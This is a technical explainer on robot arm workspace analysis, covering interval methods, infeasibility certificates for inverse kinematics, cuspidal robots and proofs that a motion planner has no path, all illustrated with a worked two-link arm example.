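To solve these equations without missing a solution, Bohigas and colleagues use a branch-and-prune method, which throws away parts of the search space only after showing that they are empty:

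1. Write the geometry and the rank condition using products of at most two variables. Give each product a name of its own, so that the equations become linear.
2. Enclose every possible solution in one large box, which is a range of values for each variable.
3. Shrink the box by finding the smallest and largest value of each variable that the linear equations allow.
4. If no values are left, discard the box. If the box is smaller than a chosen size, keep it. Otherwise cut it in half and go back to step 3 with both halves.

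Replacing a product with a new variable loses information, because the linear equations no longer tie it to the variables it came from. The method restores part of this link by enclosing, within each box, the curve $p = x^2$ in a triangle and the surface $b = xy$ in a tetrahedron. Each shape contains all of the curve or surface that lies in the box, so shrinking the box never removes a solution. The boxes that remain at the end contain every possible edge point.

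These boxes divide space into regions. Since a region has no edge inside it, the arm can reach either all of it or none of it, so testing one point shows which.

Bohigas and colleagues skip the test for many regions by checking at the border whether the arm can cross into them. This step is less rigorous, because they check one point in each box and assume the rest of the box behaves the same way. But they use it only to mark regions as reachable. They mark a region as unreachable only if it is the unbounded space around the robot or if their solver finds no configuration for the test point. A mistake at the border can therefore only cause a false alarm, in which an unreachable region is marked as reachable.

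An older method, by Haug and colleagues, starts from a known configuration, moves in a straight line until it hits an edge, and then follows that edge. It is fast, but if a machine's workspace has several separate pieces, it finds only the one it started in. *A Complete Method for Workspace Boundary Determination*, a shorter version of the work by Bohigas, Ros and Manubens, compares the two methods on a flat platform with three extending legs. The older method traced one piece of the workspace, while branch-and-prune found them all, using 152,082 boxes and 780 seconds on eight computers. Branch-and-prune also exposed an error in a published map, which showed a barrier where the platform can pass.

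The amount of computation rises steeply with the dimension of the workspace, and in practice the limit is three dimensions, which is enough to bound the tip's position. The longer paper includes a Stewart platform, a plate on six extending legs, held at a fixed orientation. Computing its workspace took 45 minutes and produced 1.7 million boxes. The method doesn't yet handle collisions, but leaving them out can only make the computed workspace too large, so the result is still an outer bound.

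### Calculating with ranges

Interval analysis sorts boxes in a similar way but needs only ordinary formulas. It replaces each number in a formula with a range, and the result is a range certain to contain every possible answer. *Joint space and workspace analysis of a two-DOF closed-chain manipulator* (Chablat, 2010) applies this to a mechanism with two legs, each made of two links, that meet at a shared tip. For each square of the plane, the program computes the range of distances from each leg's base. If the smallest distance from either base exceeds that leg's full length, the whole square is out of reach. If both ranges fit within what the legs can span, the whole square is reachable. Otherwise, the program divides the square into four and tests each part, down to a chosen size.

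We can try this on the two-link arm if we ignore the shoulder's stops. Take a square that runs from 0.86 to 0.96 m in front of the shoulder and from 0 to 0.10 m to the left. Its distances from the shoulder range from 0.86 to about 0.965 m, which fall on both sides of the 0.9 m limit, so the square is undecided. If we split it into quarters, the two farther ones begin at 0.91 m and are out of reach, while the nearer two stay undecided. A map based only on the square's centre, at 0.911 m, would have marked the whole square as unreachable, although the arm can touch its near edge.

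Most squares don't need to be divided, because they lie well inside or well outside the limit. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, Chablat's program evaluated the leg formulas 36,893 times, instead of the more than a million times needed to test every square.

The ranges are often wider than necessary. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives $x - x$ a range from −1 to 1, even though the answer is always 0, because it treats the two appearances of $x$ as unrelated. The extra width never causes a reachable square to be classified as unreachable, but it leaves more squares undecided, and a safety limit has to count every undecided square as reachable.

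### Proving that no joint values exist

Sometimes the question is whether the robot can reach a single pose, such as the one its gripper needs to close around a particular handle. An analytic inverse kinematics (IK) solution settles this, where one exists. A failed numerical search doesn't prove that the pose is out of reach, and *Inverse Kinematics for Serial Kinematic Chains via Sum of Squares Optimization* (Marić, Giamou et al., 2019) warns that people may wrongly conclude from such a failure that the problem has no solution.

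Algebra can provide a proof instead. Write $c$ and $s$ for the cosine and sine of the two-link arm's elbow angle. A target 1.0 m from the shoulder requires $c = 1.475$, and every angle satisfies $c^2 + s^2 = 1$. Substituting gives $s^2 = -1.176$. No real number has a negative square, so no elbow angle reaches the target.

Larger problems allow the same kind of argument. Suppose that the arm's constraints have the form $g_j \geq 0$ (the joint limits) and $h_k = 0$ (the geometry and the target pose), where all of these are polynomials in the sines and cosines. An infeasibility certificate is an identity

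$$-1 = \sigma_0 + \sum_j \sigma_j g_j + \sum_k p_k h_k,$$

in which each $\sigma$ is a sum of squares and each $p_k$ can be any polynomial. If some configuration met all the constraints, the right-hand side would be zero or more at that configuration, and it can't be, because it equals −1. Finding such an identity may be hard work, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

Programs search for these proofs using a relaxation, an easier problem whose solutions include all those of the original. If the easier problem has no solution, neither does the original. A moment relaxation treats the arm as if it could be in several configurations with different probabilities, and checks whether any set of averages, such as the average of $c_1$ or of $c_1 s_2$, could satisfy the constraints. A real configuration is the special case in which one possibility has probability 1, so the relaxation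 never excludes it. Including averages of longer products adds conditions that tighten the relaxation, but the problem grows quickly.

### How well the proofs work without obstacles

In *Globally Optimal Solution to Inverse Kinematics of 7DOF Serial Manipulator* (2020), Trutman, Safey El Din and colleagues tried moment relaxations on the seven-joint KUKA LBR iiwa. They drew 10,000 random poses, some inside the workspace and some outside. The direct approach left 32.4% of the poses undecided. The next tighter relaxation would have raised the number of variables from 3,060 to 38,760 and taken hours per pose.

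Trutman and colleagues instead simplified the equations. They showed that the original equations, which contain products of up to four variables, have equivalents with products of at most two. On this arm, the target pose also fixes the elbow angle, which removes two more variables. The same level of relaxation then took about eight seconds per pose and left 1.2% of poses undecided. For the rest, it either found the best configuration or reported that none existed. They leave the −1 identity to future work, so anyone who relies on a report that no configuration exists has to trust the solver.

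Votroubek and Kroupa (2023) gave the same kind of problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, in *Globally Optimal Inverse Kinematics as a Non-Convex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Program*. Gurobi splits the ranges of the variables, solves a relaxation in each piece and discards the pieces that can't contain a better solution, much as branch-and-prune does. Votroubek and Kroupa drew random joint angles for the KUKA, ignoring the joint limits, and computed where the hand would end up, to get a mix of reachable and unreachable poses. Of 1,000 poses, 345 were infeasible. Gurobi took 1.1 seconds on average to establish that a pose was infeasible and 0.44 seconds to solve a feasible one. On the seven-joint arm of the iCub humanoid robot, it detected infeasible poses in 0.02 seconds on average.

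This test is demanding because the KUKA could reach every generated pose if its joints turned freely. A sphere around the shoulder would therefore not have proved any of them out of reach. All 345 poses are out of reach only because of the joint limits. If those limits are only settings that the controlling software can change, the same software can make all 345 poses reachable.

Gurobi doesn't return a certificate either, and Votroubek and Kroupa note that its log seems to omit too much to reconstruct the whole search. Their formulation also runs on SCIP, a free, open-source solver, but SCIP took 5.7 seconds on average for feasible KUKA poses, compared with 0.26 for Gurobi. In *Convex Geometric Motion Planning on Lie Groups via Moment Relaxation*, Teng, Jasour and colleagues (2023) do claim to produce infeasibility certificates. They report either an optimal solution or a certificate for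 most of their test cases, which include IK for ordinary arms, though the solver had some numerical trouble.

### Why obstacles make proofs harder

*Convex Iteration for Distance-Geometric Inverse Kinematics* (Giamou, Marić and colleagues, 2021) shows where the difficulty comes from with a small example. An arm that moves in a plane has two links of length 1, with its shoulder at (0, 0) and its target at (1, 1). To reach the target, its elbow must be at (1, 0) or (0, 1). The example places a round obstacle of radius 0.5 at (1, 0), which leaves only (0, 1). If we add another such obstacle at (0, 1), the arm can't reach the target.

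A simple relaxation misses this because it only requires the elbow to clear each obstacle on average. If the elbow is at each position with probability one half, its squared distance from the centre of the first obstacle is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, which averages 1. This exceeds the required 0.25, and the same holds for the other obstacle. The relaxed problem therefore has a solution, so it can't prove that the target is out of reach. Geometrically, the relaxation lets the elbow rise out of the plane and pass over both obstacles. It can still rule out a target that is too far away, since two links of length 1 can't span a distance of 2.1 in any number of dimensions.

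A tighter relaxation does give a proof. Let the elbow be at $(x, y)$. The link lengths require $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ and $x + y = 1$, so $xy = 0$, $x^2 = x$ and $x^3 = x$, and likewise for $y$. The first obstacle requires $1.75 - 2x \geq 0$. Multiplying this by $x^2$, which can't be negative, gives $-0.25x \geq 0$. Likewise, the second obstacle gives $-0.25y \geq 0$. Since $x + y = 1$, adding the two gives $-0.25 \geq 0$, which is false, so no elbow position satisfies all the constraints.

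That proof needed products of three variables for an arm with two possible postures. An arm with seven joints usually has a continuous family of postures for each pose. Every obstacle blocks only some of these postures, but a proof has to rule out all of them together.

Giamou and colleagues tested how often a simple relaxation succeeds anyway. Their program, CIDGIK, describes an arm by the distances between points on its joints. They gave it 10,000 infeasible poses for the UR10, a six-joint arm, with spherical obstacles at the corners of a cube around its base. They knew every pose was infeasible because an analytic solver lists all eight arm configurations for a given pose, and each one hit an obstacle. They left out the easy cases, in which the target pose itself puts the end-effector or the last joint before it inside an obstacle. CIDGIK certified 152 of the 10,000 poses (1.5%) as infeasible.

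In the same surroundings, CIDGIK also failed to find a solution for about a third of the poses that the UR10 could reach. A failed search is therefore very weak evidence that a pose is out of reach, even when the program can sometimes prove that a pose is unreachable.

The 1.5% is a poor result if the proof must account for obstacles, but a proof for a safety limit usually doesn't need to. A proof that ignores the furniture is easier to find and still holds after someone moves the furniture. For a six-joint arm with an analytic solution, listing the configurations and checking each one for collisions is better than a relaxation in any case.

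### From single poses to a margin

A certificate that a pose is unreachable rules out only one position and orientation. The gripper might still reach the same point from another direction, or reach a point a millimetre away. To protect a valve, the proof has to cover every orientation at every position within some distance of the valve.

One way to do this is to make the target's coordinates variables, each with a small range. Votroubek and Kroupa propose something similar for designing robots, with the arm's own dimensions as variables. Chablat suggests entering link lengths as ranges to allow for manufacturing errors, but leaves the calculation to future work. The target's coordinates and the link lengths could both be variables in the same search. If the solver finds no solution for any target in a small cube and any link lengths within tolerance, then no arm built to that tolerance can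 reach any point in the cube. Every added variable makes the search longer, so the figure of one second per pose can't be used to estimate how long this would take.

Rounding can also cause mistakes. Solvers accept an equation as satisfied when the error falls below a small threshold, so a pose very close to the edge of the robot's reach can be misclassified. The configurations that Trutman and colleagues found missed their targets by a median of less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre in position and about 0.006° in rotation. Those errors were measured only where a configuration was found, so they don't limit the error in a report that none exists.

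An explicit certificate avoids this problem. Suppose that, after rounding, the two sides of the −1 identity differ by a small leftover polynomial. Sines and cosines never exceed 1 in size, so the leftover can't exceed the sum of its coefficients' absolute values. If that sum is below 1 and the sums of squares are exact, the contradiction still holds.

Hardware errors matter more than rounding, and the formula for the grid also shows how to add them up. An error in a link's length moves the tip by at most that error. If a joint's stop is off by a small angle, the tip can move by at most $R_i$ times that angle in radians. If each link of the two-link arm may be 1 mm too long or too short, and each stop may be 0.1° out of place, the lengths contribute up to 2 mm and the stops up to 1.3 × 0.00175 m, or 2.3 mm, for a total of up to 4.3 mm. Any error in the base's position adds to this total.

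The half-degree grid cleared the switch with just over 1 mm to spare, so its proof fails once these tolerances are included. With 0.2° steps, which take about five seconds to compute, the grid needs a margin of only 2.3 mm. The total is then 6.5 mm out of the available 7, and the proof holds again. But the remaining half millimetre is less than the thickness of any real fingertip. It makes more sense to move the switch 5 cm farther back, where it is outside the sphere and adding up the link lengths is enough to prove it is out of reach.

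## Does a path exist to every place in the workspace?

Knowing that a place is in the workspace doesn't tell us how the arm would get there from its present configuration. We can ask whether the arm can get from one place to another by any route, or whether it can follow a prescribed route, such as a weld seam, without leaving it. The answers can differ even when there are no obstacles.

### Getting there by any route

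An ordinary arm on a fixed base can move between any two places in its workspace, as long as it can't hit anything, including itself. Its joint limits make its configuration space a box, so a straight line between any two configurations stays within those limits. The arm follows that line when every joint turns steadily from its starting value to its final value.

Chablat and Wenger (1999), in *On the Characterization of the Regions of Feasible Trajectories in the Workspace*, call a workspace N-connected if the robot can move between any two of its points. They note that a serial arm, whose links form a single chain, always has an N-connected workspace when there are no collisions. Obstacles can cut the free part of the workspace into separate pieces. Without obstacles, a safety limit doesn't depend on where the arm starts.

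Machines whose links form closed loops are more complicated. Chablat and Wenger give the example of a two-legged mechanism like the one Chablat mapped with interval analysis. Its workspace is in one piece, but no permitted motion connects some of its points. To move between them, the machine would have to pass through a parallel singularity, a position in which it can't resist a push and the motors lose control of the tip. Chablat and Wenger assume that such crossings don't happen, but they mention earlier work in which particular machines did cross. A safety limit should therefore cover both parts of the workspace, because the tip may still move when the motors lose control of it.

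### Following a set route

The two-link arm can fail to follow a prescribed route. Its links are 0.5 m and 0.4 m long, and its shoulder can turn up to 170° in either direction. Suppose the tip has to follow an arc of radius 0.6 m centred on the shoulder, anticlockwise from 100° (just behind the left side) round the back to 260° (just behind the right side).

The IK test from the first section gives $\cos q_2 = (0.36 - 0.41)/0.40 = -0.125$, so the elbow has to stay bent at 97.2° to one side or the other. The angle between the upper link and the line from shoulder to tip is then 41.4°, and the tip's direction is

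$$\varphi = q_1 + 41.4° \quad \text{or} \quad \varphi = q_1 - 41.4°,$$

depending on which way the elbow bends. Solving for the shoulder angle at five points along the arc gives:

| Direction of the tip | Shoulder angle, elbow at +97° | Shoulder angle, elbow at −97° |
|---|---|---|
| 100° | 59° | 141° |
| 140° | 99° | none within the stops |
| 180° | 139° | −139° |
| 220° | none within the stops | −99° |
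| 260° | −141° | −59° |

Every row has at least one solution, and so do the points in between, so the arm can reach the whole arc. But neither column has a solution in every row. The shoulder hits its stop when the tip gets to about 211° with the elbow at +97°, and about 129° with the elbow at −97°. Changing from one posture to the other means straightening the elbow, which takes the tip off the arc and out to 0.9 m, so no continuous motion can follow the arc from end to end.

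Leaving the arc briefly to switch postures wouldn't help either. At 180°, where both postures work, the shoulder would have to get from 139° to −139°. It can't turn through 180°, so it would have to turn 277° the other way, swinging the arm round the front. No route round the back works at any distance from the shoulder. Because the forearm is shorter than the upper link, the tip's direction never differs from the upper link's by more than 53.1°, so the tip can get no farther anticlockwise than 170° + 53.1°, or about 223°.

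The arm can easily reach the end point by keeping its elbow at +97° and turning its shoulder from 59° to −141°, which moves the tip clockwise round the front, along the rest of the same circle. At one radian per second this takes 3.5 seconds, while the arc round the back would have taken 2.8 seconds.

### Aspects and t-connected regions

In 1986, while working on software for programming robots offline, Borrel and Liégeois introduced a tool for predicting which routes will fail in this way. They divided the configuration space into aspects, which are the largest connected regions that contain no singularities. Within an aspect, a continuous path joins any two configurations, and $\det J \neq 0$ at every configuration. The borders of an aspect are singularities and joint limits.

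Within its joint limits, the two-link arm is singular only when its elbow is straight, so it has two aspects, one for each direction the elbow can bend.

A t-connected region is a part of the workspace in which the end-effector can follow any continuous path that stays inside it. Wenger and Chablat (2022), in *A review of cuspidal serial and parallel manipulators*, explain that on most industrial robots, each aspect contains at most one configuration for any given pose, so a continuous path through the places an aspect covers corresponds to a continuous motion of the joints. Those places therefore form a t-connected region.

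The two-link arm has two such regions, which are mirror images of each other. Each is the full ring except for a 20° gap, where the shoulder's stops block the arm. On the 0.6 m circle, the gap runs from 211° to 231° for one posture and from 129° to 149° for the other. The arm can follow any path along the circle that avoids one of the gaps, if it starts in the right posture. For example, it can go from 100° to 200° with the elbow at +97°, but with the elbow at −97° it gets stuck at 129°. The arc from 100° to 260° crosses both gaps, so the arm can't follow it in either posture. Nearer the rim, where the elbow is straighter, both gaps lie closer to the line straight back from the base, and eventually they overlap in the sliver behind the base that the arm can't reach at all.

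Factories use these regions to decide where to put the work. Wenger (2016), in *Cuspidal Robots*, gives the example of a SCARA robot cutting an L-shaped plate. SCARA robots are a common type whose two main links swing in a horizontal plane. The robot can cut the outline in one motion only if the whole outline lies in one region. If the ends of the L are in different regions, somebody has to move the plate.

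If the two-link arm's shoulder could turn freely, both gaps would disappear, and each posture would cover the whole ring. But freely turning joints don't always make the whole workspace t-connected. Zein, Wenger and Chablat (2007), in *An Exhaustive Study of the Workspace Topologies of All 3R Orthogonal Manipulators*, sorted arms with three such joints by whether they have this property. In the family with no offsets between the joints, the whole workspace is t-connected if the upper link is longer than the forearm, but not if it is shorter.

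### Close by, but a long way round

A person steering a robot by hand runs into the same problem, because the robot may have to rearrange itself to reach something that looks close. *On-the-Fly Workspace Visualization for Redundant Manipulators* (Kunze, 2016) therefore distinguishes two workspaces. The generally accessible workspace contains every pose the end-effector can take, however much the arm must rearrange itself to get there. The directly accessible workspace contains only the poses the end-effector can reach from its present one in a single straight move or a single turn about a fixed axis.

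Kunze's program draws both workspaces for a seven-joint KUKA arm. It finds the generally accessible workspace by solving inverse kinematics at every point of a grid. It finds the directly accessible workspace by moving a virtual copy of the arm in many directions until a joint reaches its limit or the arm reaches a singularity. This workspace changes whenever the arm moves, so the program redraws it at least eight times a second.

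On the two-link arm, the difference can be large. Suppose the tip is on the 0.6 m circle at 205°, with the elbow at +97°, and the target is on the same circle at 225°. The target is 21 cm away, but it lies in the gap for this posture. To reach it, the shoulder has to turn 257° back round the front while the elbow bends over to the other side. At one radian per second, this takes four and a half seconds, and the arm sweeps across most of its workspace.

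An operator can use the directly accessible workspace to see where the next straight move can reach, but it is a poor basis for a safety limit. A learned policy issues one command after another, so it can take a detour when a straight move is blocked. The sweep across the front is also a hazard, because someone standing there may see the arm working on the far side of its base and not expect it to come round.

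### Cuspidal robots

Some arms can move from one IK solution to another without passing through a singularity, although the two-link arm cannot. Roboticists long assumed that no arm could, and Borrel and Liégeois published a proof of this in 1986. According to Wenger, nobody noticed that the proof was wrong because it confirmed what everyone already believed. In 1988, Parenti-Castelli and Innocenti presented six-joint arms that could change posture without passing through a singularity, and Burdick found three-joint ones. Wenger formalised the phenomenon in 1992, but other researchers took several more years to accept it.

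Arms of this kind are now called cuspidal robots. Wenger and Chablat's standard example has three joints whose axes are at right angles to one another, with no joint limits. The arm can reach one point near the middle of its workspace in four configurations, two of which are, in radians,

$$(-0.9,\ -0.7,\ 2.5) \quad \text{and} \quad (-2.9,\ -3.0,\ -0.2).$$

If all three joints turn steadily from the first set of values to the second, the determinant of the Jacobian stays positive, so the arm never passes through a singularity. The tip traces a loop back to its starting point, but the arm ends up in a different posture. The loop goes around a cusp, a point where three IK solutions merge into one, and the robots are named after these cusps.

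An aspect of a cuspidal robot can therefore contain several configurations for the same pose, so the aspects no longer show which routes are possible. The example arm has four IK solutions in an inner part of its workspace and two in the part around it. Wenger and Chablat draw a straight line from the outer part through the inner part and out the other side. The arm can reach every point on the line and has no joint limits or obstacles, but it can't follow the line. The posture in which it enters the inner part no longer exists at the far side, and the posture it would need to leave doesn't exist where it entered. The arm can still reach the end of the line by a detour, because its configuration space is connected.

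Finding the t-connected regions of such an arm requires dividing each aspect further, along characteristic surfaces. These surfaces consist of the non-singular configurations that put the tip on one of the aspect's own borders in the workspace. For the example arm, they give four t-connected regions, where the aspects alone would have suggested two. Wenger (2010) points out in *Cuspidal and Noncuspidal Robot Manipulators* that the arm can follow any path inside one of these regions and also some paths that pass from one region to another, so the regions give a conservative estimate of the paths it can follow.

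A robot can trace some closed routes only once. Wenger and Chablat show a rectangle that the example arm can trace, but the arm finishes the lap in a different posture. On the second lap it reaches a singularity and has to stop. So a successful test run doesn't show that the robot can repeat the route.

In the 1990s ABB swapped the first two joints of a standard design to make the IRB 6400C, an arm that swept out less space, so that car factories could place robots closer together. ABB withdrew the robot about a year after launch. Customers had reported trouble planning its movements, and researchers later showed that it was cuspidal. Most industrial arms are not cuspidal because some of their joint axes are parallel or meet at a point. Joint limits can also prevent cuspidal behavior. The GMF P150, a painting robot, has a cuspidal geometry, but its joint limits leave only two IK solutions,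 and a singularity always separates them.

### Tests on commercial robots

Several arms now on sale are cuspidal, including some marketed for work alongside people. Elias and Wen (2025), in *Path Planning and Optimization for Cuspidal 6R Manipulators*, tested two of them, the ABB GoFa and the FANUC CRX-10iA/L, on straight-line moves that specified the hand's position and orientation at every point. They demonstrated the problems in the manufacturers' own simulators, which run virtual copies of the real controllers.

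To find which postures can follow a line, Elias and Wen sample a few hundred points along it and compute all the IK solutions at each. They connect two solutions at neighbouring points if the joints can get from one to the other in a small step. Any unbroken chain of connected solutions from the start of the line to its end is a feasible path, and the shortest chain moves the joints least.

One line for the GoFa has eight IK solutions at the start and ten at the end, but only six feasible paths connect them, so the arm can't follow the line to its end from at least two of the eight starting postures. One line for the CRX has eight solutions at each end and up to twelve in between, but only two feasible paths. Other lines have no feasible path from any starting posture. Elias and Wen searched through random straight moves and concluded that these failures seem to be more common on the CRX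 than on the GoFa.

Elias and Wen also found that non-cuspidal robots can have this problem. The ABB IRB 6640 is a large, conventional industrial arm. In a vertical slice through its base, its shoulder-forward postures cover one ring and its shoulder-back postures cover another, centred on the opposite side of the base. They drew a path that stays within the area the two rings cover together, but it crosses the hole in the forward ring and goes beyond the outer edge of the backward one, so neither posture can follow all of it. They add that joint limits keep this from being a problem on the real robot.

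When a straight move fails at a singularity, the standard software doesn't show whether the robot started in the wrong posture or whether no posture would have worked. The simulators also return at most eight IK solutions for each of the two cuspidal robots, although both can have up to sixteen, so they may omit a posture that would have worked. Elias and Wen's method is more thorough, but it can miss solutions too, and its results depend on how finely they divide the line. They partly compensate by also linking solutions two points apart, but failing to find a chain of linked solutions still doesn't prove that the route is impossible.

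Researchers disagree about whether to build cuspidal robots. Wenger and Chablat recommend avoiding them because they are hard to program. Elias and Wen think the planning software is at fault, and point out that offset wrists allow simpler mechanical designs. The choice matters little for a limit on reach, because the sphere around the shoulder is just as valid for a cuspidal arm, but it matters more to people working nearby. Elias and Wen describe a welding robot that changes posture during a closed weld. If its program begins with a command to move the joints to their starting values, the robot may make a large and unexpected movement before the next weld.

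### When an impossible route offers protection

Suppose a hose lies along the two-link arm's arc from 100° to 260°, and the arm is holding a blade. The arm can't slit the hose from end to end in a single stroke, but it can slit it from 100° to 211°, swing round the front, and slit the rest from the other side. It can also cut the hose at any point. The impossible route prevents only the unbroken stroke, so it doesn't protect the hose from damage.

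An impossible route does help when the harm would come from the route itself. Suppose the arm moves hot pans from a stove at 100° to a table at 260°, and there is a chair directly behind the base. The shoulder's stops prevent the arm from swinging all the way round the back, so it can't carry a pan over the chair on the way to the table. It can still hold a pan over the chair, though, because the chair is well within reach. If having a pan over the chair at all is dangerous, the chair has to be moved.

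This limited protection is lost if the shoulder's stops are only settings that someone can change, and it is weaker if the arm doesn't have to hold its hand at a particular angle. Elias and Wen's counts apply to moves that fix all six numbers of the pose. If the task is only to touch something, the hand can turn on the way. A six-joint arm then has three more joints than it needs, which may allow a route that was impossible with the hand's angle fixed. A safety line for the two-link arm therefore has to run all the way round the base, even if every job in its program is on the left.

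## What does it show when a planner finds no path?

Without obstacles, an ordinary arm can move between any two places in its workspace. With obstacles, where it can go depends on where it starts, and the usual way to check whether it can reach a place is to run a planner. Finding a path proves that it can, but because of how planners search, failing to find one doesn't prove that it can't.

### How planners search

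With six or seven joints, the free part of the configuration space is too complicated to write down, so most planners explore it by random sampling. A probabilistic roadmap planner (PRM) builds a network of configurations:

1. Draw random configurations and discard those in which the robot hits something.
2. Try to join each remaining configuration to its neighbours by a straight line in configuration space, checking closely spaced points along the line for collisions.
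3. Keep the lines that are free of collisions.
4. Join the start and the goal to the network in the same way, and search it for a route.
5. If there is no route, add more samples.

A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) grows outward from the start instead. The planner draws a random configuration, finds the nearest one in the tree, and extends the tree a short step from there towards the random one if nothing is in the way. A common variant, RRT-Connect, grows one tree from the start and another from the goal and tries to join them.

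These planners are probabilistically complete. If a path exists with a little room on every side, the chance of finding one tends to one as the planner keeps sampling. For a roadmap, the usual argument covers the path with $k$ small regions, placed so that the planner succeeds once every region contains a sample. If each region fills at least a fraction $p$ of the configuration space, the formula for missed map cells applies to each of them, so the chance that $N$ samples miss one or more is at most

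$$k\,e^{-pN},$$

which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. But nobody can use this formula to decide when to stop, because $k$ and $p$ depend on the path that the planner is looking for.

The formula also applies only when a path exists. If there is none, the planner keeps sampling until somebody stops it. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025) conclude in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* that a timeout doesn't guarantee that no path exists.

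### A wall and a post

The two-link arm is simple enough that we can prove by hand that no path exists. Suppose a circular wall with a radius of 0.8 m surrounds the base, and a thin post stands 0.45 m from the shoulder, straight ahead at angle zero.

The tip stays inside the wall only if $0.41 + 0.40\cos q_2 < 0.64$, so the elbow must stay bent by at least 54.9° to one side or the other and can't straighten to change sides. The upper link is 0.5 m long, so it hits the post whenever the shoulder angle is zero. The shoulder's stops at 170° prevent the link from swinging around the other way.

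The free configuration space therefore splits into four parts, one for each combination of signs of the shoulder and elbow angles. The forearm can also hit the post, but only when the upper link is within 49.5° of the post and the elbow is bent back towards it by more than 115°. These collisions cut a slit in two of the parts but don't divide either one.

The arm starts with its tip 0.6 m out at 100°, the shoulder at 59° and the elbow at +97°. The target is at the same distance, at 260°. The arm can touch it with the shoulder at −141° and the elbow at +97°, or with the shoulder at −59° and the elbow at −97°, and neither configuration hits anything. In the empty workspace of the previous section, the arm reached the target by swinging round the front. With the post in place, there is no path. The shoulder angle is positive at the start and negative in both solutions, so it would have to pass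 through zero, where the upper link hits the post at any elbow angle.

That proof doesn't depend on the wall, but the proof for a target at 20° on the same circle does. The arm can touch this target with the shoulder at −21° and the elbow at +97°, or with the shoulder at 61° and the elbow at −97°. The post blocks the way to the first configuration, and to get to the second the arm would have to straighten its elbow, which the wall prevents. Every point on the 0.6 m circle has a collision-free IK solution, but from this start the tip can reach only the part between 41° and 211°, less than half the circle.

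### A gap in the wall

Now suppose the wall has a 2 cm gap at 90° and the forearm is thin enough to fit. The arm can push its forearm out through the gap, straighten its elbow and pull the forearm back in with the elbow bent the other way. That gives it a path to the target at 20°.

To get through, the arm has to turn its elbow by 110° while its forearm stays in the gap, and at each elbow angle the shoulder can move by only 1.4°. The configurations that meet these conditions make up about 0.15% of the configuration space and form what roboticists call a narrow passage. This passage curves too much for a straight line to run through it from end to end, so a roadmap can't cross it without at least one sample inside. The table shows the chance of getting such a sample, which is an upper limit on the planner's chance of success.

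| Width of the gap | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 14% | 79% | almost 100% |
| 5 mm | 4% | 32% | 98% |
| 1 mm | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

A path exists in every row, but somebody who stops at 1,000 samples would very probably conclude, wrongly, that a 1 mm gap leaves the target out of reach. Extra joints can make the problem much worse. If getting through also required four more joints to each stay within a tenth of their range, the passage would take up a ten-thousandth of its present share.

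Measured times vary just as widely. Thomas and colleagues ran RRT-Connect on three simulated scenes in which a path existed. The planner averaged 2.7 seconds for a five-joint arm reaching into a frame, 40 seconds for a four-joint arm reaching into a tighter frame, and 120 seconds for a four-joint arm reaching into a shelf past a red block. The tightness of the opening evidently mattered more than the number of joints. With a 30-second limit, the planner would often have failed in both four-joint scenes.

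The shelf scene came in two versions. With a second red block in place, the arm has no path to its target. Removing that block opens the narrow passage that RRT-Connect needed two minutes to find. So for the first minute, someone watching the planner would often be unable to tell whether the arm could reach its target.

### What a proof has to contain

A complete planner always finishes, either with a path or with a correct report that there is none. Such planners exist, but *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) cites an old result that motion planning is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. In practice, methods that divide the whole free space into exact cells rarely handle more than four dimensions, according to *Complete Motion Planning using Workspace-Fibered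 Decomposition for nR-Planar Manipulator* (Rath and Thomas, 2026).

A proof that no path exists can be much smaller than a description of the free space, because it needs only a barrier between start and goal. Li and Dantam define an infeasibility proof as a closed surface $\mathcal{M}(q) = 0$ that lies entirely in the obstacle region of the configuration space and satisfies

$$\mathcal{M}(q_{\text{start}})\,\mathcal{M}(q_{\text{goal}}) < 0.$$

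The function has opposite signs at the start and the goal, so any path between them has to cross the surface, and the robot hits something at the crossing.

For the two-link arm and the target at 260°, the function can be the shoulder angle, $\mathcal{M}(q) = q_1$. It is 59° at the start and −141° or −59° at the goal, and the arm hits the post wherever it is zero. The configurations where it is zero form a line that runs from one elbow stop to the other, so the arm can't go around it. For the target at 20° with an unbroken wall, the function can be the smaller of the two joint angles. It is 59° at the start and −21° or −97° at the goal, and the arm hits either the post or the wall wherever it is zero.

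### Learning the barrier

With more joints, nobody can guess the function by looking at the scene. In *Learning Proofs of Motion Planning Infeasibility*, Li and Dantam (2021) get it from a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell two groups apart. The examples come from a roadmap planner that runs at the same time. One group contains the configurations that the planner has connected to the goal, and the other contains the rest. The candidate barrier is the surface where the classifier switches from one answer to the other.

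The method must check a learned surface before it counts as a proof. It covers the surface with a mesh of small simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents) and tests whether the whole mesh lies in the obstacle region. If parts of the mesh are free, the method gives those free configurations to the planner as new samples and retrains the classifier. The new samples may also lead the planner to a path, since they lie where it had found no connection. The 2021 version worked for arms with three and four joints. Li and Dantam later proved that when no path exists, the learned surface converges to a valid proof exponentially in the number of configurations in the planner's network, but this result doesn't establish how long to wait in a particular case.

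Meshing and collision checking took more than 95% of the running time, so the 2024 version moved both to a graphics card. Over 30 trials per scene, it averaged 8 seconds for one five-joint arm, 22 seconds for another, and just under a minute for each of two six-joint arms. The times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 38 seconds in one of the six-joint scenes. Li and Dantam expect that more powerful cards could handle seven joints in a reasonable time, but they haven't shown it.

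The 2024 version checks the points where the mesh crosses the surface, so it could miss a hole between two neighbouring points if the mesh is too coarse. It also represents the robot as a set of spheres, which the paper describes in one place as enclosing the robot and in another as inscribed in it. Only inscribed spheres are safe for showing that no path exists. Enclosing spheres can block a gap that the real robot fits through, just as enlarged robot models make a mapped workspace too small.

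### Filling in a grid

Thomas and colleagues look for the barrier on a grid instead. They divide each joint's range into equal steps and mark every cell as free. Then they sample random cells, mark the ones where the robot hits something as blocked, and use a standard image-processing routine to split the remaining cells into connected regions. If the start and the goal end up in different regions, the program reports that there is no path, and otherwise it takes more samples.

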